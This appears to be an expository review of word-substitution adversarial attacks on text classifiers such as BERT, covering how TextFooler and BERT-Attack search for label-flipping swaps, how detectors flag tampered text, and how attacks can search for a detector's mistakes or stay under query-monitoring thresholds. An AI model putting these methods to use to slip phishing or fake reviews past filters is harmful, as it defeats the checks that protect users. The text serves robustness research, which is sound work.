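# Naturalness detectors as constraints on word-substitution attacks, and whether evading a detector makes an attack less noticeable

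## Word-substitution attacks and how they are detected

A text classifier is a program that labels text, for example by marking an email as spam, a comment as toxic, or a film review as favourable. A word-substitution attack replaces a few words of a text, usually with near-synonyms, until the classifier gives the wrong label. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example and the classifier under attack the victim classifier. Developers run these attacks to test how easily a classifier can be fooled, but someone could also use them to get a fake review or phishing email past a filter.

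An adversarial example should keep its meaning for a human reader and look like ordinary writing. Early attacks tried to ensure this with simple limits, such as a cap on the number of changed words, but the results often read badly. In *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) therefore also required a second model, trained to recognise tampered text, to score the result as normal. Researchers disagree about what this requirement achieves, partly because different papers use "natural", "undetectable" and "imperceptible" to mean different things.

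### The attack as a search problem

Write $F$ for the victim classifier, $X$ for a text that it labels correctly, and $X_{adv}$ for the altered text. The attacker looks for an $X_{adv}$ such that

$$F(X_{adv}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad d(X_{adv}, X) < \sigma$$

where $d$ measures how far the altered text has moved from the original and $\sigma$ is the largest move allowed. Nearly all the difficulty sits in $d$. Without it the attacker could throw the review away and write a different one.

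Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, state a further condition that most papers leave implicit: $H(X_{adv}) = H(X)$, where $H$ is the label that a human reader would give. This condition makes the victim's new label a mistake. If the altered review really is hostile, a classifier that calls it hostile is correct. An automatic attack cannot consult a human reader while it runs, so it uses $d$ as a stand-in for human judgment.

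Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the victim's parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit texts and read the output, which may include a score for each label or only the label itself. The two best-known word-substitution attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, are black-box attacks that need the scores.

### TextFooler and BERT-Attack

TextFooler comes from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. It starts by working out which words the victim classifier depends on. It deletes each word $w_i$ in turn, submits the shortened text, and records how far the score of the correct label $Y$ falls:

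$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\backslash w_i})$$

If deleting a word flips the label, the attack adds the rise in the new label's score to that word's importance score. It then sorts the words by importance and removes function words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them breaks the grammar.

Next it takes the most important word and collects up to 50 possible substitutes using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place related words close together. These vectors are "counter-fitted", meaning they were adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. TextFooler keeps a substitute only if its vector is close enough to the original word's, it is the same part of speech, and the whole sentence stays similar to the version before the swap. It then submits the sentence once with each remaining substitute. If any of them flips the label, TextFooler picks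 the one that leaves the sentence closest to the original and stops. Otherwise it picks the substitute that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves to the next word on the list.

Jin and colleagues tested this attack on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, after training it further to classify texts. On MR, a collection of one-sentence film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. On average, the attack changed 16.7% of the words and submitted 166 queries per review. The ranking step accounts for much of this drop, because accuracy fell only to 68.3% when the researchers changed the same share of words but picked them at random.

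*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) kept this outline but changed the source of the substitutes. It ranks the words by covering each one with a blank token instead of deleting it, and it finds substitutes with a second copy of BERT. BERT was trained to fill in blanked-out words, so it can propose words that fit a given slot. The attack gives it the sentence with the target word still in place and takes the most probable words for that position. If "cat" were blanked out of "I like the cat", nothing left in the sentence would favor "cat" over "dog". BERT splits rare words into fragments, and for those the attack tries combinations of fragments and keeps the most fluent. It then swaps words one at a time until the label flips, as TextFooler does.

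On IMDB, a set of film reviews averaging 215 words, BERT-Attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, using 454 queries per review. TextFooler cut it to 13.6%, but changed 6.1% of the words and used 1,134 queries per review.

TextFooler and BERT-Attack can choose bad substitutes for different reasons. TextFooler draws its candidates from the original word's neighbours in embedding space, regardless of the sentence, so it can pick a synonym for the wrong sense. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a man "shows" ransom money to another, and the attack replaces "shows" with "testify". BERT-Attack draws its candidates from the context, so a substitute can fit the sentence but mean the opposite of the original word. BERT-Attack filters out known antonyms in sentiment tasks, but the paper acknowledges that some substitutes are still antonyms or unrelated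 to the original word.

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepWordBug, an attack that finds the important words in a text and changes their letters to misspell them. For example, it changes "heart" to "herat", which a classifier with a fixed vocabulary treats as an unknown word. A human reader usually recognizes the intended word easily.

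*Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022), a second paper from the Shanghai group, shows one film review as altered by each of three attacks. The original was labelled "positive", and each altered version was labelled "negative". All three attacks left the opening of the review, which says that no knowledge of music is necessary, unchanged. They changed the rest of the sentence as follows.

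| Version | End of the sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | appreciate the film's easygoing blend of comedy and romance |
| DeepWordBug | appreciate the film's easygoing blsend of comedy and romance |
| TextFooler | acknowledging the film's easygoing mixtures of mockery and ballad |
| BERT-Attack | understand the film's its straight hybrid of satire and - defaulted |

TextFooler's individual swaps are understandable, since mockery is a sort of comedy and a ballad can be a romance, but nobody would write the resulting sentence. BERT-Attack's version is no better here, even though the method takes context into account.

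(Both Shanghai papers describe TextFooler's synonyms as coming from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary, and BERT-Attack as blanking out the word that it replaces. The papers that introduced the attacks contradict this on both points, and the account above follows them.)

### From BERT to large language models

These attacks date from 2018 to 2020 and targeted the classifiers of the time, which were recurrent and convolutional networks and the common 110-million-parameter version of BERT. Classifiers of that generation are still vulnerable. Enhos and colleagues (December 2025) reran the attacks on a BERT classifier for IMDB reviews, where TextFooler succeeded on 99.0% of texts and BERT-Attack on 99.6%. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) studies the same two attacks against BERT, RoBERTa and Flan-T5, the largest of which has 250 million parameters.

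When the classifier is a large language model prompted to label a review, it often returns only the label, without the score that TextFooler needs to rank words. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) gets round this by prompting the model to state its confidence, then choosing substitutions that lower the stated number until the label changes. *LBA* (2026) uses only the label, under a tight cap on queries. In one example, it fooled LLaMA-7b-chat, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, by replacing "notch" with "buttocks" and "prompt" with "expeditious". The paper presents this example as more fluent than what rival attacks produce, though the wording is still odd.

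An attacker can also prepare adversarial examples against one model and try them on a different one, which is called a transfer attack. *SEP-Attack* (2026) does this against BERT, two older kinds of network, and commercial services, one of which runs a Llama model. It reports a 97.9% success rate on IMDB against a BERT classifier protected by a defence called Shield.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) finds that search systems, the reward models used to train chatbots, and text-generating models have vulnerabilities similar to those of classifiers. It also finds that word swaps guided by the attacked model's gradients tend to produce gibberish, while swaps guided by a BERT-style fill-in-the-blank model are much more readable and still succeed.

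Word substitution also works on a newer type of language model, but a test on a seven-billion-parameter chat model is weak evidence about how well it works on the strongest models of that type. The 2022 experiments with detectors attacked BERT and two models of similar size, so their percentages apply to that generation of models.

### The usual limits

In place of a single $d$, attacks combine several rough measures.

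- Sentence-embedding similarity. An encoder, usually Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each text into a vector. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, $x \cdot y / (\lVert x \rVert \lVert y \rVert)$, which equals 1 when they point the same way.
- Share of words changed: the number of replaced words divided by the length of the text.
- Added grammar errors. LanguageTool, a rule-based checker, counts the errors in both versions, and the attack limits the difference.
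- Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, often a small GPT-2. Odd wording raises it.

Character-level attacks such as DeepWordBug instead use edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one text into the other.

In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to standardise these limits to compare defences on equal terms. They required a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 and allowed at most 50 synonyms per word. An attack could change 30% of the words in news items, which average 44 words, and 10% in IMDB reviews, which average 208 by their count. That is about 13 and 20 words respectively. They also capped the number of queries. They note that most existing attacks do not limit the share of changed words and sometimes replace every word in a sentence.

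A bad sentence can easily satisfy any of these measures. A cap on the number of changed words doesn't restrict which words change, and a single "not" can reverse a review. Jin and colleagues observe that the sentence encoder is less sensitive to changes in meaning in texts under about 20 words, and the MR reviews average 20 words.

The settings also vary from paper to paper, sometimes for the same attack. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as TextFooler's minimum similarity between a word and its substitute, while Enhos and colleagues list 0.5. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) show in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* how much such differences can distort a comparison. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than that of an older attack that searches with a genetic algorithm, but this was because TextFooler's limits were looser. When Morris and colleagues ran both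 search methods under identical limits, the older one succeeded more often (95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's own limits).

### Counting successes and detections

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds a version that the victim classifier gets wrong. At the accuracies Jin and colleagues report, BERT would label 860 of 1,000 MR reviews correctly before the attack and 115 after it. The attack therefore flips 745 of 860, a success rate of 86.6%. Morris and colleagues give the same figure for TextFooler on this dataset. Dividing all the wrong answers by all the reviews would give 88.5%, but that would count 140 reviews that BERT got wrong before the attack.

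A detector is a model or rule that decides whether a text has been tampered with. Two rates measure its performance. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial texts that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of untouched texts that it flags by mistake. Against TextFooler on MR, the detector that Wang and colleagues trained had a true positive rate of 80.2% and a false positive rate of 3.8%. On 500 adversarial and 500 untouched reviews, those rates mean 401 correct detections and 19 false alarms.

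That excellent-looking result depends on half the reviews being adversarial. Suppose a website receives 10,000 reviews, of which 100 are adversarial. The same detector catches 80 of them but also flags about 376 honest reviews, so fewer than one in five flagged reviews is an attack. On SST-2, another set of short film reviews, the false positive rate was 18.9%, which would produce roughly 1,870 false alarms on the same website.

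### Families of detector

Four kinds of detector recur in the literature, and they look for different traces.

- Detectors trained on attack output are classifiers that learn from examples of original and attacked texts. The detector of Wang and colleagues is a BERT model of this kind, and its output probability is the anomaly score that their added limit uses.
- Frequency-based detectors exploit the tendency of attacks to replace common words with rare ones. The best known, FGWS, puts common words back and checks whether the victim's answer shifts.
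- Confidence-based detectors look at how sure the victim classifier is. TextFooler and BERT-Attack stop as soon as the label flips, which tends to leave the text only just on the wrong side of the line.
- Distance-based detectors compare the victim's internal representation of a text with those of its training texts, and flag the outliers.

A provider can also look for attacks by monitoring customers' queries rather than examining the text. Enhos and colleagues point out that a single account sending hundreds of near-identical queries attracts attention, and they designed their own attack to need fewer than 30 queries per text. This kind of monitoring doesn't assess whether a text looks natural, so from here on "detected" means that a machine flagged the text itself.

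### Why "imperceptible" means something else in text

The study of adversarial examples began with images. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can shift thousands of them by amounts too small for a person to notice, even when comparing the original and altered images side by side. The ordinary distance between the two lists of numbers is also a reasonable guide to how different the images look.

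Words cannot be changed in small increments, so "two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable", as Morris and colleagues put it. Anyone who sees both versions of the film review in the table can point to every change, and could do so even if the attack were perfect. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, note that some attack papers nevertheless name imperceptibility as a goal without defining it. For text, we can ask whether a reader who sees only the altered version comes to believe that a computer has changed it. Here, "suspicion" means that belief.

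Morris and colleagues use the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to distinguish suspicion from other ways a change to a text can fail. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" loses the meaning without breaking the grammar, and changing "compare" to "compares" does the reverse. Beginning the line with "Am I gonna compare thee" leaves both more or less intact, but a reader who knows that Shakespeare never wrote "gonna" will suspect that someone has altered the text.

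Semantic fidelity, the first of these, requires preserving both the meaning and the correct label. A substitution that preserves one usually preserves the other, but not always. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label if the task is to distinguish modern from early modern English. Jin and colleagues describe the reverse risk in tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another, where a swap that looks harmless can change the answer. For example, "A kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat, but "A girl is running" does not.

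Text can also contain errors without looking suspicious. Tonni and colleagues show a review in which "graced" has become "gaced", and suggest that this might not arouse much suspicion, because people make typos. Their TextFooler version of the same review has "usa childish comedies" where the original had American teen comedies, which is much less likely to be a human mistake. Suspicion also depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues observe that a sentence could pass in a small child's homework but look suspicious in an academic paper.

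Machine detection is a fourth matter, and typos show why it should be considered separately. In the second Shanghai paper, a detector trained on DeepWordBug's output distinguished its misspelled MR reviews from unaltered ones with 97.2% accuracy. The corresponding detector for TextFooler reached 86.3%. If Tonni and colleagues are right about how readers react to a stray typo, people may forgive DeepWordBug's changes even though machines detect them more easily than TextFooler's.

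Each property has its own test. Researchers measure detection with the two rates above and grammar with a grammar checker. To measure fidelity, they show people both versions and ask whether the meaning is the same, or show only the altered text and ask for its label. To measure suspicion, Morris and colleagues gave judges a shuffled mix of real and altered sentences and asked them to identify the altered ones. Judges who could not tell the two apart would be right half the time.

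## The case that a detector constraint makes attacks natural

Jin and colleagues set three requirements for TextFooler's output. People should still give the altered text its original label, the text should keep its meaning, and it should look natural and grammatical. They reported that TextFooler met all three.

Wang and colleagues accept that word-substitution attacks fool BERT, but they argue that most of the texts that fool it are unnatural, in that nobody would write them and readers can tell them apart from real ones. If so, BERT's mistakes on those texts are a poor guide to how it would handle real reviews.

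Wang and colleagues made this case in two 2022 papers, one for a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics and a longer one for a journal. In both, an attack counts as successful only if the detector also scores the result as normal. They expect this rule to remove the unnatural examples, so that the remaining successes measure the classifier's robustness more fairly.

### What the usual limits let through

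The journal paper gives an example of a sentence that satisfies the usual limits and is still plainly wrong. A review praises the director Sam Raimi and his team, who "couldn't have done any better" in bringing Spider-Man to the screen. After the attack, they "couldn't have done any best". In a second example, "So aggressively cheery" becomes "Thereby powerfully cheery". Wang and colleagues list how each altered sentence scores:

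| Measure | Limit | "any best" | "Thereby powerfully" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | above 40% | 85.2% | 86.6% |
| Share of words changed | below 20% | 4.8% | 18.2% |
| Added grammar errors | none | 0 | 0 |
| Anomaly score | below 50% | 97.6% | 92.9% |

"Any best" passes the first three limits easily. The attack changed about one word in twenty, the rest of the sentence is identical, and "best" is close in meaning to "better". LanguageTool finds no new error, although any fluent speaker would notice one, so only the detector rejects the sentence.

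Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, help explain why the usual limits miss such errors. Using news items that TextFooler had attacked, they tested whether the similarity of two word vectors separates true synonyms from bad substitutes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It separated true synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly (0.980), but much less well from synonyms of the wrong sense (0.627). Against other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", it scored only 0.433, because those forms tend to be closer to the original word than a true synonym is. A stricter minimum similarity therefore favours the kind of swap that turned "better" into "best".

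The other limits did no better in Chiang and Lee's tests. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the sentence similarity about as little as replacing them with synonyms, and replacing them with random common words still left it at roughly 0.80 or more. To test LanguageTool, they took 1,039 news items in which it found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per item.

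These filters matter because most of the candidate words are poor substitutes. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of a word in TextFooler's vector space, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense. This strict count included only synonyms listed in WordNet. They did not ask people to judge the other candidates, and readers would probably accept some of them.

Word-substitution attacks often introduce errors that people rarely make. In 3,115 altered texts, Morris and colleagues found 294 cases of "a" or "an" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", compared with 20 in the originals. When they mixed MR movie reviews altered by TextFooler with real ones, judges told the two apart with 69.2% accuracy. Morris and colleagues also suggested training a model to make the same judgement, two years before Wang and colleagues used such a model to constrain attacks.

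A simpler remedy is to tighten the existing limits. Morris and colleagues tried this, using human ratings to choose minimum similarities of 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and adding a LanguageTool check. TextFooler's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR and from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB. However, Chiang and Lee found that this stricter attack often produces wrong word forms, which score high on similarity and get past LanguageTool. A detector trained on whole sentences could catch some of these errors, so it may help where tighter thresholds do not.

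Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, also concluded that attack papers overstate BERT's weakness, but they studied meaning rather than naturalness. They showed crowd workers 100 substitutions from each of four attacks, with the surrounding words, and asked whether each change preserved the meaning. For TextFooler, 24% of substitutions had an average rating of at least "somewhat agree". An attack usually changes several words, and every change has to preserve the meaning. If each has a 24% chance of doing so, two changes will both succeed only about 6% of the time. Based on how many words each attack changes, Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successes preserved the meaning. For BAE, another attack, which uses BERT to propose words, the figure was about 1%. The calculation treats the words in a sentence as independent, a simplification that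 Hauser and colleagues argue makes these estimates too high.

### How the detector works

The detector sorts texts into two classes, untouched and tampered with. Like any BERT model, it splits a text into words and word fragments, puts a special marker in front of them, and computes a vector for each piece that reflects its context. The marker isn't a word, so its vector $h_0$ can serve as a summary of the whole text. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, this vector has 768 numbers. A final layer turns it into two probabilities:

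$$y_d = \mathrm{softmax}(W_d\,\mathrm{dropout}(h_0) + b_d)$$

Here $W_d$ and $b_d$ are numbers that the model learns during training. They produce a raw score for each class, and the softmax function converts the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1. During training, dropout sets random entries of $h_0$ to zero so that the detector doesn't come to depend on a few of them. The anomaly score is the probability of the class "tampered with", which has the label 1:

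$$\mathrm{Score}(X) = \mathrm{Prob}(\hat{y}_d = 1 \mid X)$$

Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, which is $-\log \mathrm{Score}(X)$ for a tampered text and $-\log(1 - \mathrm{Score}(X))$ for an untouched one. The penalty is largest when the model is confident and wrong. For example, a tampered text adds about 0.1 if it scores 0.9 and 2.3 if it scores 0.1.

In the conference paper, training has two stages:

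1. Wang and colleagues modify ordinary sentences in the same way as the attack, but only once and without checking whether the result fools the victim classifier. To imitate TextFooler, for example, they replace a portion of the words with synonyms. The detector learns to tell these artificial sentences from the originals.
2. They run the actual attack on the training texts and train the detector to tell the resulting adversarial examples from the originals.

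The artificial sentences are meant to teach the detector what modified text looks like in general, and the attack output teaches it to recognise adversarial text. The labels record only whether a text is modified, and no one rated the sentences for naturalness. The conference paper reports results for one detector per combination of dataset and attack.

The design comes from *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021). There, the detector and the victim classifier were two final layers on top of one shared BERT model. On MR, the detector caught 84% of attacked reviews, and 90% of the reviews it flagged had been attacked. Bao and colleagues took this as disproof of the claim that word-substitution attacks are hard to detect. The 2022 papers also make the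 detector's output a condition that the attack has to meet.

Detectors need more examples to learn word substitutions than misspellings. With 100 adversarial examples, a detector for DeepWordBug, which misspells words, reached 95.0% accuracy. A detector for TextFooler, which substitutes words, reached only 74.6% and kept improving markedly until it had about 4,000 examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that a misspelling produces an unknown word, which is an obvious clue, while a bad synonym is unusual only in its meaning or grammar. If they are right, the TextFooler detector has to learn something about how words fit together, which is closer to what a reader means by "natural".

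The sample scores in the conference paper are mostly consistent with this interpretation. Wang and colleagues report an anomaly score of 0.3% for a favourable review that says a film has seldom so closely matched the spirit of a man and his work. TextFooler's version, which has "closely confronted the esprit of a fella and his cooperate", scores 98.7%. BERT-Attack's version, which ends with a stray "because", scores 98.3%, and DeepWordBug's, which has two misspelled words, scores 99.2%.

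They also show the output of SCPN, an attack that paraphrases whole sentences. Its version, "There's rarely a film of a man and his job", scores only 0.4%. Someone could conceivably write that sentence, but it no longer says whether the film is good.

### Attack success under the constraint

Wang and colleagues add the anomaly score to the search problem as one more condition:

$$F(X_{adv}) \neq F(X), \quad d(X_{adv}, X) < \sigma, \quad \mathrm{Score}(X_{adv}) < 0.5$$

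Each attack keeps its own measure $d$ and limit $\sigma$. A text that flips the victim's label but scores 0.5 or more on the detector no longer counts as a success. The exact cut-off matters little, because nearly all texts score close to 0 or 1.

They ran three attacks on BERT classifiers for four datasets. MR, SST-2 and IMDB are film-review datasets. MNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier has to decide how the second relates to the first, such as whether it follows from the first. The attacks change only the second sentence of each pair. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, without and then with the constraint.

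| Dataset | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 80.5 → 35.2 | 84.7 → 13.9 | 82.2 → 8.5 |
| SST-2 | 61.0 → 31.4 | 87.2 → 11.5 | 78.3 → 2.8 |
| IMDB | 86.6 → 40.4 | 87.5 → 18.9 | 74.2 → 23.2 |
| MNLI | 86.5 → 38.3 | 89.8 → 15.2 | 76.8 → 25.2 |

Before any attack, BERT labels 864 out of 1,000 MR reviews correctly (86.4%). Without the constraint, TextFooler flips about 696 of those 864, which lowers BERT's accuracy to about 17%. With the constraint, it flips about 304, and accuracy falls to about 56%. By this measure, BERT still has a serious weakness, but it labels most reviews correctly under the constrained attack.

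Wang and colleagues call the size of the drop surprising because these attacks try many versions of a text. Even so, they often fail to find one that both fools the victim model and passes the detector.

BERT-Attack has the highest success rate on all four datasets until the constraint is added. TextFooler then overtakes it, because TextFooler keeps 44% to 51% of its successes while BERT-Attack keeps 13% to 22%. This is unexpected, since BERT-Attack chooses words to fit their context and should produce more fluent text. Choosing words this way may not be enough to get the whole sentence past a detector trained on BERT-Attack's output.

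To check that the result wasn't specific to BERT, Wang and colleagues repeated the MR experiment, attacking two later models of similar size, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. RoBERTa is a version of BERT trained on more data with an improved procedure. ELECTRA was trained to detect words that another model had replaced.

| Victim on MR | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.5 → 35.2 | 84.7 → 13.9 | 82.2 → 8.5 |
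| RoBERTa | 67.6 → 36.3 | 73.7 → 17.4 | 83.8 → 10.4 |
| ELECTRA | 63.6 → 33.6 | 70.8 → 14.2 | 79.4 → 7.9 |

The drop appears with all three victim models. RoBERTa and ELECTRA resist TextFooler noticeably better than BERT without the constraint, but with it, the attack's success rates against the three models are within three percentage points of one another. The newer models' advantage against TextFooler therefore comes almost entirely from texts that the detector would have rejected. If those texts are unnatural, the usual tests overstate how much more robust the newer models are on realistic input.

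### Attacks the detector had not seen

A detector trained on one attack might simply learn that attack's habits, such as a liking for certain rare words. If so, a low anomaly score would mean only that a text doesn't resemble TextFooler's output. For the journal paper, Wang and colleagues therefore trained a general detector on adversarial examples from all four datasets and from DeepWordBug, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and SCPN together. They then tested it on three attacks that had played no part in its training:

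- TextBugger, which changes letters.
- An attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which replaces words. This is the older genetic-algorithm attack that Morris and colleagues compared with TextFooler.
- An attack that uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of neural network that generates new data, to write altered sentences.

Each test used 500 adversarial and 500 untouched texts, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate. The table gives the general detector's accuracy in percent.

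| Unseen attack | MR | SST-2 | IMDB | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 96.0 | 95.6 | 93.2 | 89.1 |
| Alzantot | 87.8 | 86.5 | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| GAN | 89.9 | 89.2 | – | 85.4 |

These results are close to those for the attacks that the detector had seen. Its accuracy on TextFooler, for example, was between 87.3% and 90.4%. The weakest result was for the Alzantot attack on IMDB, where it missed 29% of the altered reviews. In most cases, the general detector outperformed the detectors that specialised in a single attack. Wang and colleagues conclude that unnatural adversarial examples have features in common, whatever method produced them, and that the anomaly score measures those features. They use the general detector's output for the anomaly score throughout the journal paper. Success rates again fell sharply when this score was the constraint. On MR, TextFooler's rate dropped from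 80.4% to 39.8%.

However, the unseen attacks somewhat resembled those the detector had been trained on. According to Chiang and Lee, the Alzantot attack takes its substitutes from the same counter-fitted word vectors as TextFooler, so the two will often produce similar bad substitutions. TextBugger, like DeepWordBug, produces misspellings. The GAN result is better evidence for common features because that attack writes altered sentences instead of swapping words or letters, but the detector had also been trained on SCPN, another attack that rewrites sentences.

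### Evidence that undetected texts are more natural

The constraint removes texts that the detector recognises. Wang and colleagues also need to show that the texts it lets through are more natural than the rest. For this they apply t-SNE to $h_0$, the summary vector that the general detector computes for each text. The method draws long vectors as points on a flat map, with similar vectors close together.

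The first map by Wang and colleagues shows 400 untouched SST-2 reviews and 400 adversarial ones, 100 from each of the four attacks. The untouched and adversarial reviews form well-separated groups, and the output of different attacks falls in the same region. A second map shows 200 untouched reviews and 200 TextFooler examples that the detector missed, and these lie close together. The researchers take this as confirmation that undetectable examples are more natural than detectable ones.

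The first map supports the idea that different attacks leave similar traces. The second is much weaker evidence, because the detector computes the anomaly score directly from $h_0$. A text with a low score must have an $h_0$ on the "untouched" side of the detector's learned boundary, so the undetected examples were likely to appear near the untouched reviews, whatever a human reader would have thought of them.

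An experiment in the conference paper offers some indirect support. Wang and colleagues made extra training data for their classifiers by replacing 30% of the words in each review with random synonyms. This raised BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.4% to 87.1%. When they instead generated versions of each review until the detector flagged one, and used only that version, accuracy rose to 88.3%. Using flagged versions instead of random ones helped less for RoBERTa (89.1% to 89.5%) and ELECTRA (90.2% to 90.4%).

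They attribute the improvement to flagged sentences adding more variety to the training data. This fits the idea that the anomaly score measures how unusual a text is. But the flagged sentences were full of random synonyms, much like the artificial sentences in the detector's first training stage, so the experiment doesn't establish that the score measures naturalness in general.

### Conclusions and acknowledged limits

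Wang and colleagues conclude that BERT and similar models are more robust than attack papers had claimed, because most successful attacks relied on unnatural, detectable text. In the journal paper, they add that researchers have concentrated on raising success rates and given too little attention to the constraints attacks should meet. They want future attacks to avoid detection, and they regard the examples that already do as the real danger to language models.

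The conference paper calls these undetected examples a small portion, which is fair for BERT-Attack. But TextFooler still fools BERT on 31% to 40% of the texts that BERT would otherwise label correctly, a failure rate too high for a secure spam filter.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test white-box attacks that use gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the victim's output. An attacker with access to the model could use them to search more efficiently. In the conference paper, they say that more than 75% of existing text attacks do not use gradients, and leave the others to future work. This is a reasonable defence of their comparison with earlier papers, but developers cannot learn from it what a better-informed attacker could do.

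In the journal paper, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may work less well on attacks other than those whose output it was trained on. They think this problem is limited because attacks of the same type produce similar text: character-level attacks always leave typos, and word-level attacks always replace some words with synonyms. But they accept that the remaining differences between attacks' texts reduce the general detector's performance.

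## The case that evading a detector is not looking natural

Wang and colleagues treat a text that passes their detector as natural, but on the opposing view, a text can pass for reasons that have little to do with how it reads. The detector may have learned to spot traces that readers don't notice, or the attack may have found a text that the detector misclassifies. Some detectors measure only how the victim classifier responds to a text, not its wording.

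### What a trained detector learns

The Shanghai detector's training labels record only whether a text is original or altered, so training rewards any clue that separates the two groups, whether or not a reader would notice it.

A little probability shows what even a perfectly trained detector would measure. Write $p_{real}(x)$ for the chance of meeting the text $x$ among real reviews, and $p_{att}(x)$ for the chance of meeting it in the attack output used for training. If the training set contains equal numbers of both, the score with the lowest average penalty is

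$$\mathrm{Score}(x) = \frac{p_{att}(x)}{p_{att}(x) + p_{real}(x)}$$

This score depends on which source is more likely to have produced the text, and a text can be very unlikely to come from either. Suppose a clumsy sentence would turn up once in ten billion real reviews and once in a hundred billion attack outputs. It scores 1/11, or about 0.09, and passes easily, though hardly anyone would write it. Conversely, a good sentence fails if the training attacks produce it more often than people do.

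Raina and Gales (2022), in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, trained a much simpler detector. It computes a weighted sum of the entries in the victim classifier's summary vector for a text, which needs only 769 parameters. They measured it by its F1 score, which combines the share of attacked texts that a detector flags with the share of flagged texts that were attacked. On a test set that is half attacked, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67. Their detector scored between 0.80 and 0.99 on five datasets.

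Perplexity, the usual measure of improbable wording, scored between 0.67 and 0.69 on the same datasets, hardly better than flagging every text. The simple detector therefore relied on features that perplexity does not capture. Part of the gap may come from the older language model that Raina and Gales used to compute perplexity. Another team's perplexity detector, which used a large GPT-2 model, caught 31% of TextFooler's output on SST-2 and 76% on a news dataset, while flagging 10% of unaltered texts.

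Raina and Gales also looked for the part of the vector that revealed the attacks. They used principal component analysis, which re-expresses the vectors along new directions, ordered by how much texts differ along each one. On a set of Twitter messages, the first few directions held most of the information the classifier needed to label the emotion. The detector worked best with roughly the fifth to the tenth, which mattered less to the classifier. They call the trace left there "residue". It identifies attacked messages well, but the experiment doesn't show whether a reader would notice anything odd in them. The Shanghai group's map of undetected texts doesn't show this either, because it plots the detector's own vectors.

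The main reply is that these detectors also work on attacks they weren't trained on. Raina and Gales trained their detector on synonym swaps in the Twitter messages, then tested it on an attack that adds the same three words to the end of every message. Its F1 score was 0.81, close to the 0.84 it reached on synonym swaps. The Shanghai group's general detector also did well on attacks outside its training data. A detector that responded only to the words TextFooler uses most couldn't do this, so the detectors must respond to something broader. That could plausibly be bad writing or some other by-product of automatic editing, and detection rates alone cannot separate the two.

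### Searching for the detector's mistakes

Even a detector that usually agrees with readers will sometimes be wrong, and an attack that searches for texts the detector accepts will tend to find the ones it wrongly accepts. If a detector wrongly passes one clumsy text in ten, an attack that can try 20 clumsy versions of a review has an 88% chance of finding at least one that passes ($1 - 0.9^{20}$), assuming each version passes or fails independently.

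*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) described this problem for the models that attacks use to check meaning. Such a model gives a similarity score $S(x, x_{adv})$, and the attack accepts the altered text if the score is at least some threshold $\varepsilon$. When an attack succeeds, the error may be in the victim classifier or in the similarity model. In a first-order adversarial example, the altered text keeps its meaning and the victim classifier is wrong. In a second-order adversarial example, the meaning has changed but the similarity score still meets the threshold.

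In one of Morris's examples, a classifier predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes two bearded men sitting side by side. The attack changes the second from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier's answer changes from "entailment" to "contradiction". The new answer is correct, but the similarity score hardly reflects the change to the sentence, so an ordinary attack would count the answer as a classifier error.

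Morris measured how easily this happens by running two attacks at a range of thresholds:

1. An attack on the classifier replaces words with synonyms from WordNet. Morris counts its successes as first-order examples.
2. An attack on the similarity model replaces at least three words with antonyms. It succeeds if the similarity score stays above the threshold, and Morris counts these successes as second-order examples.

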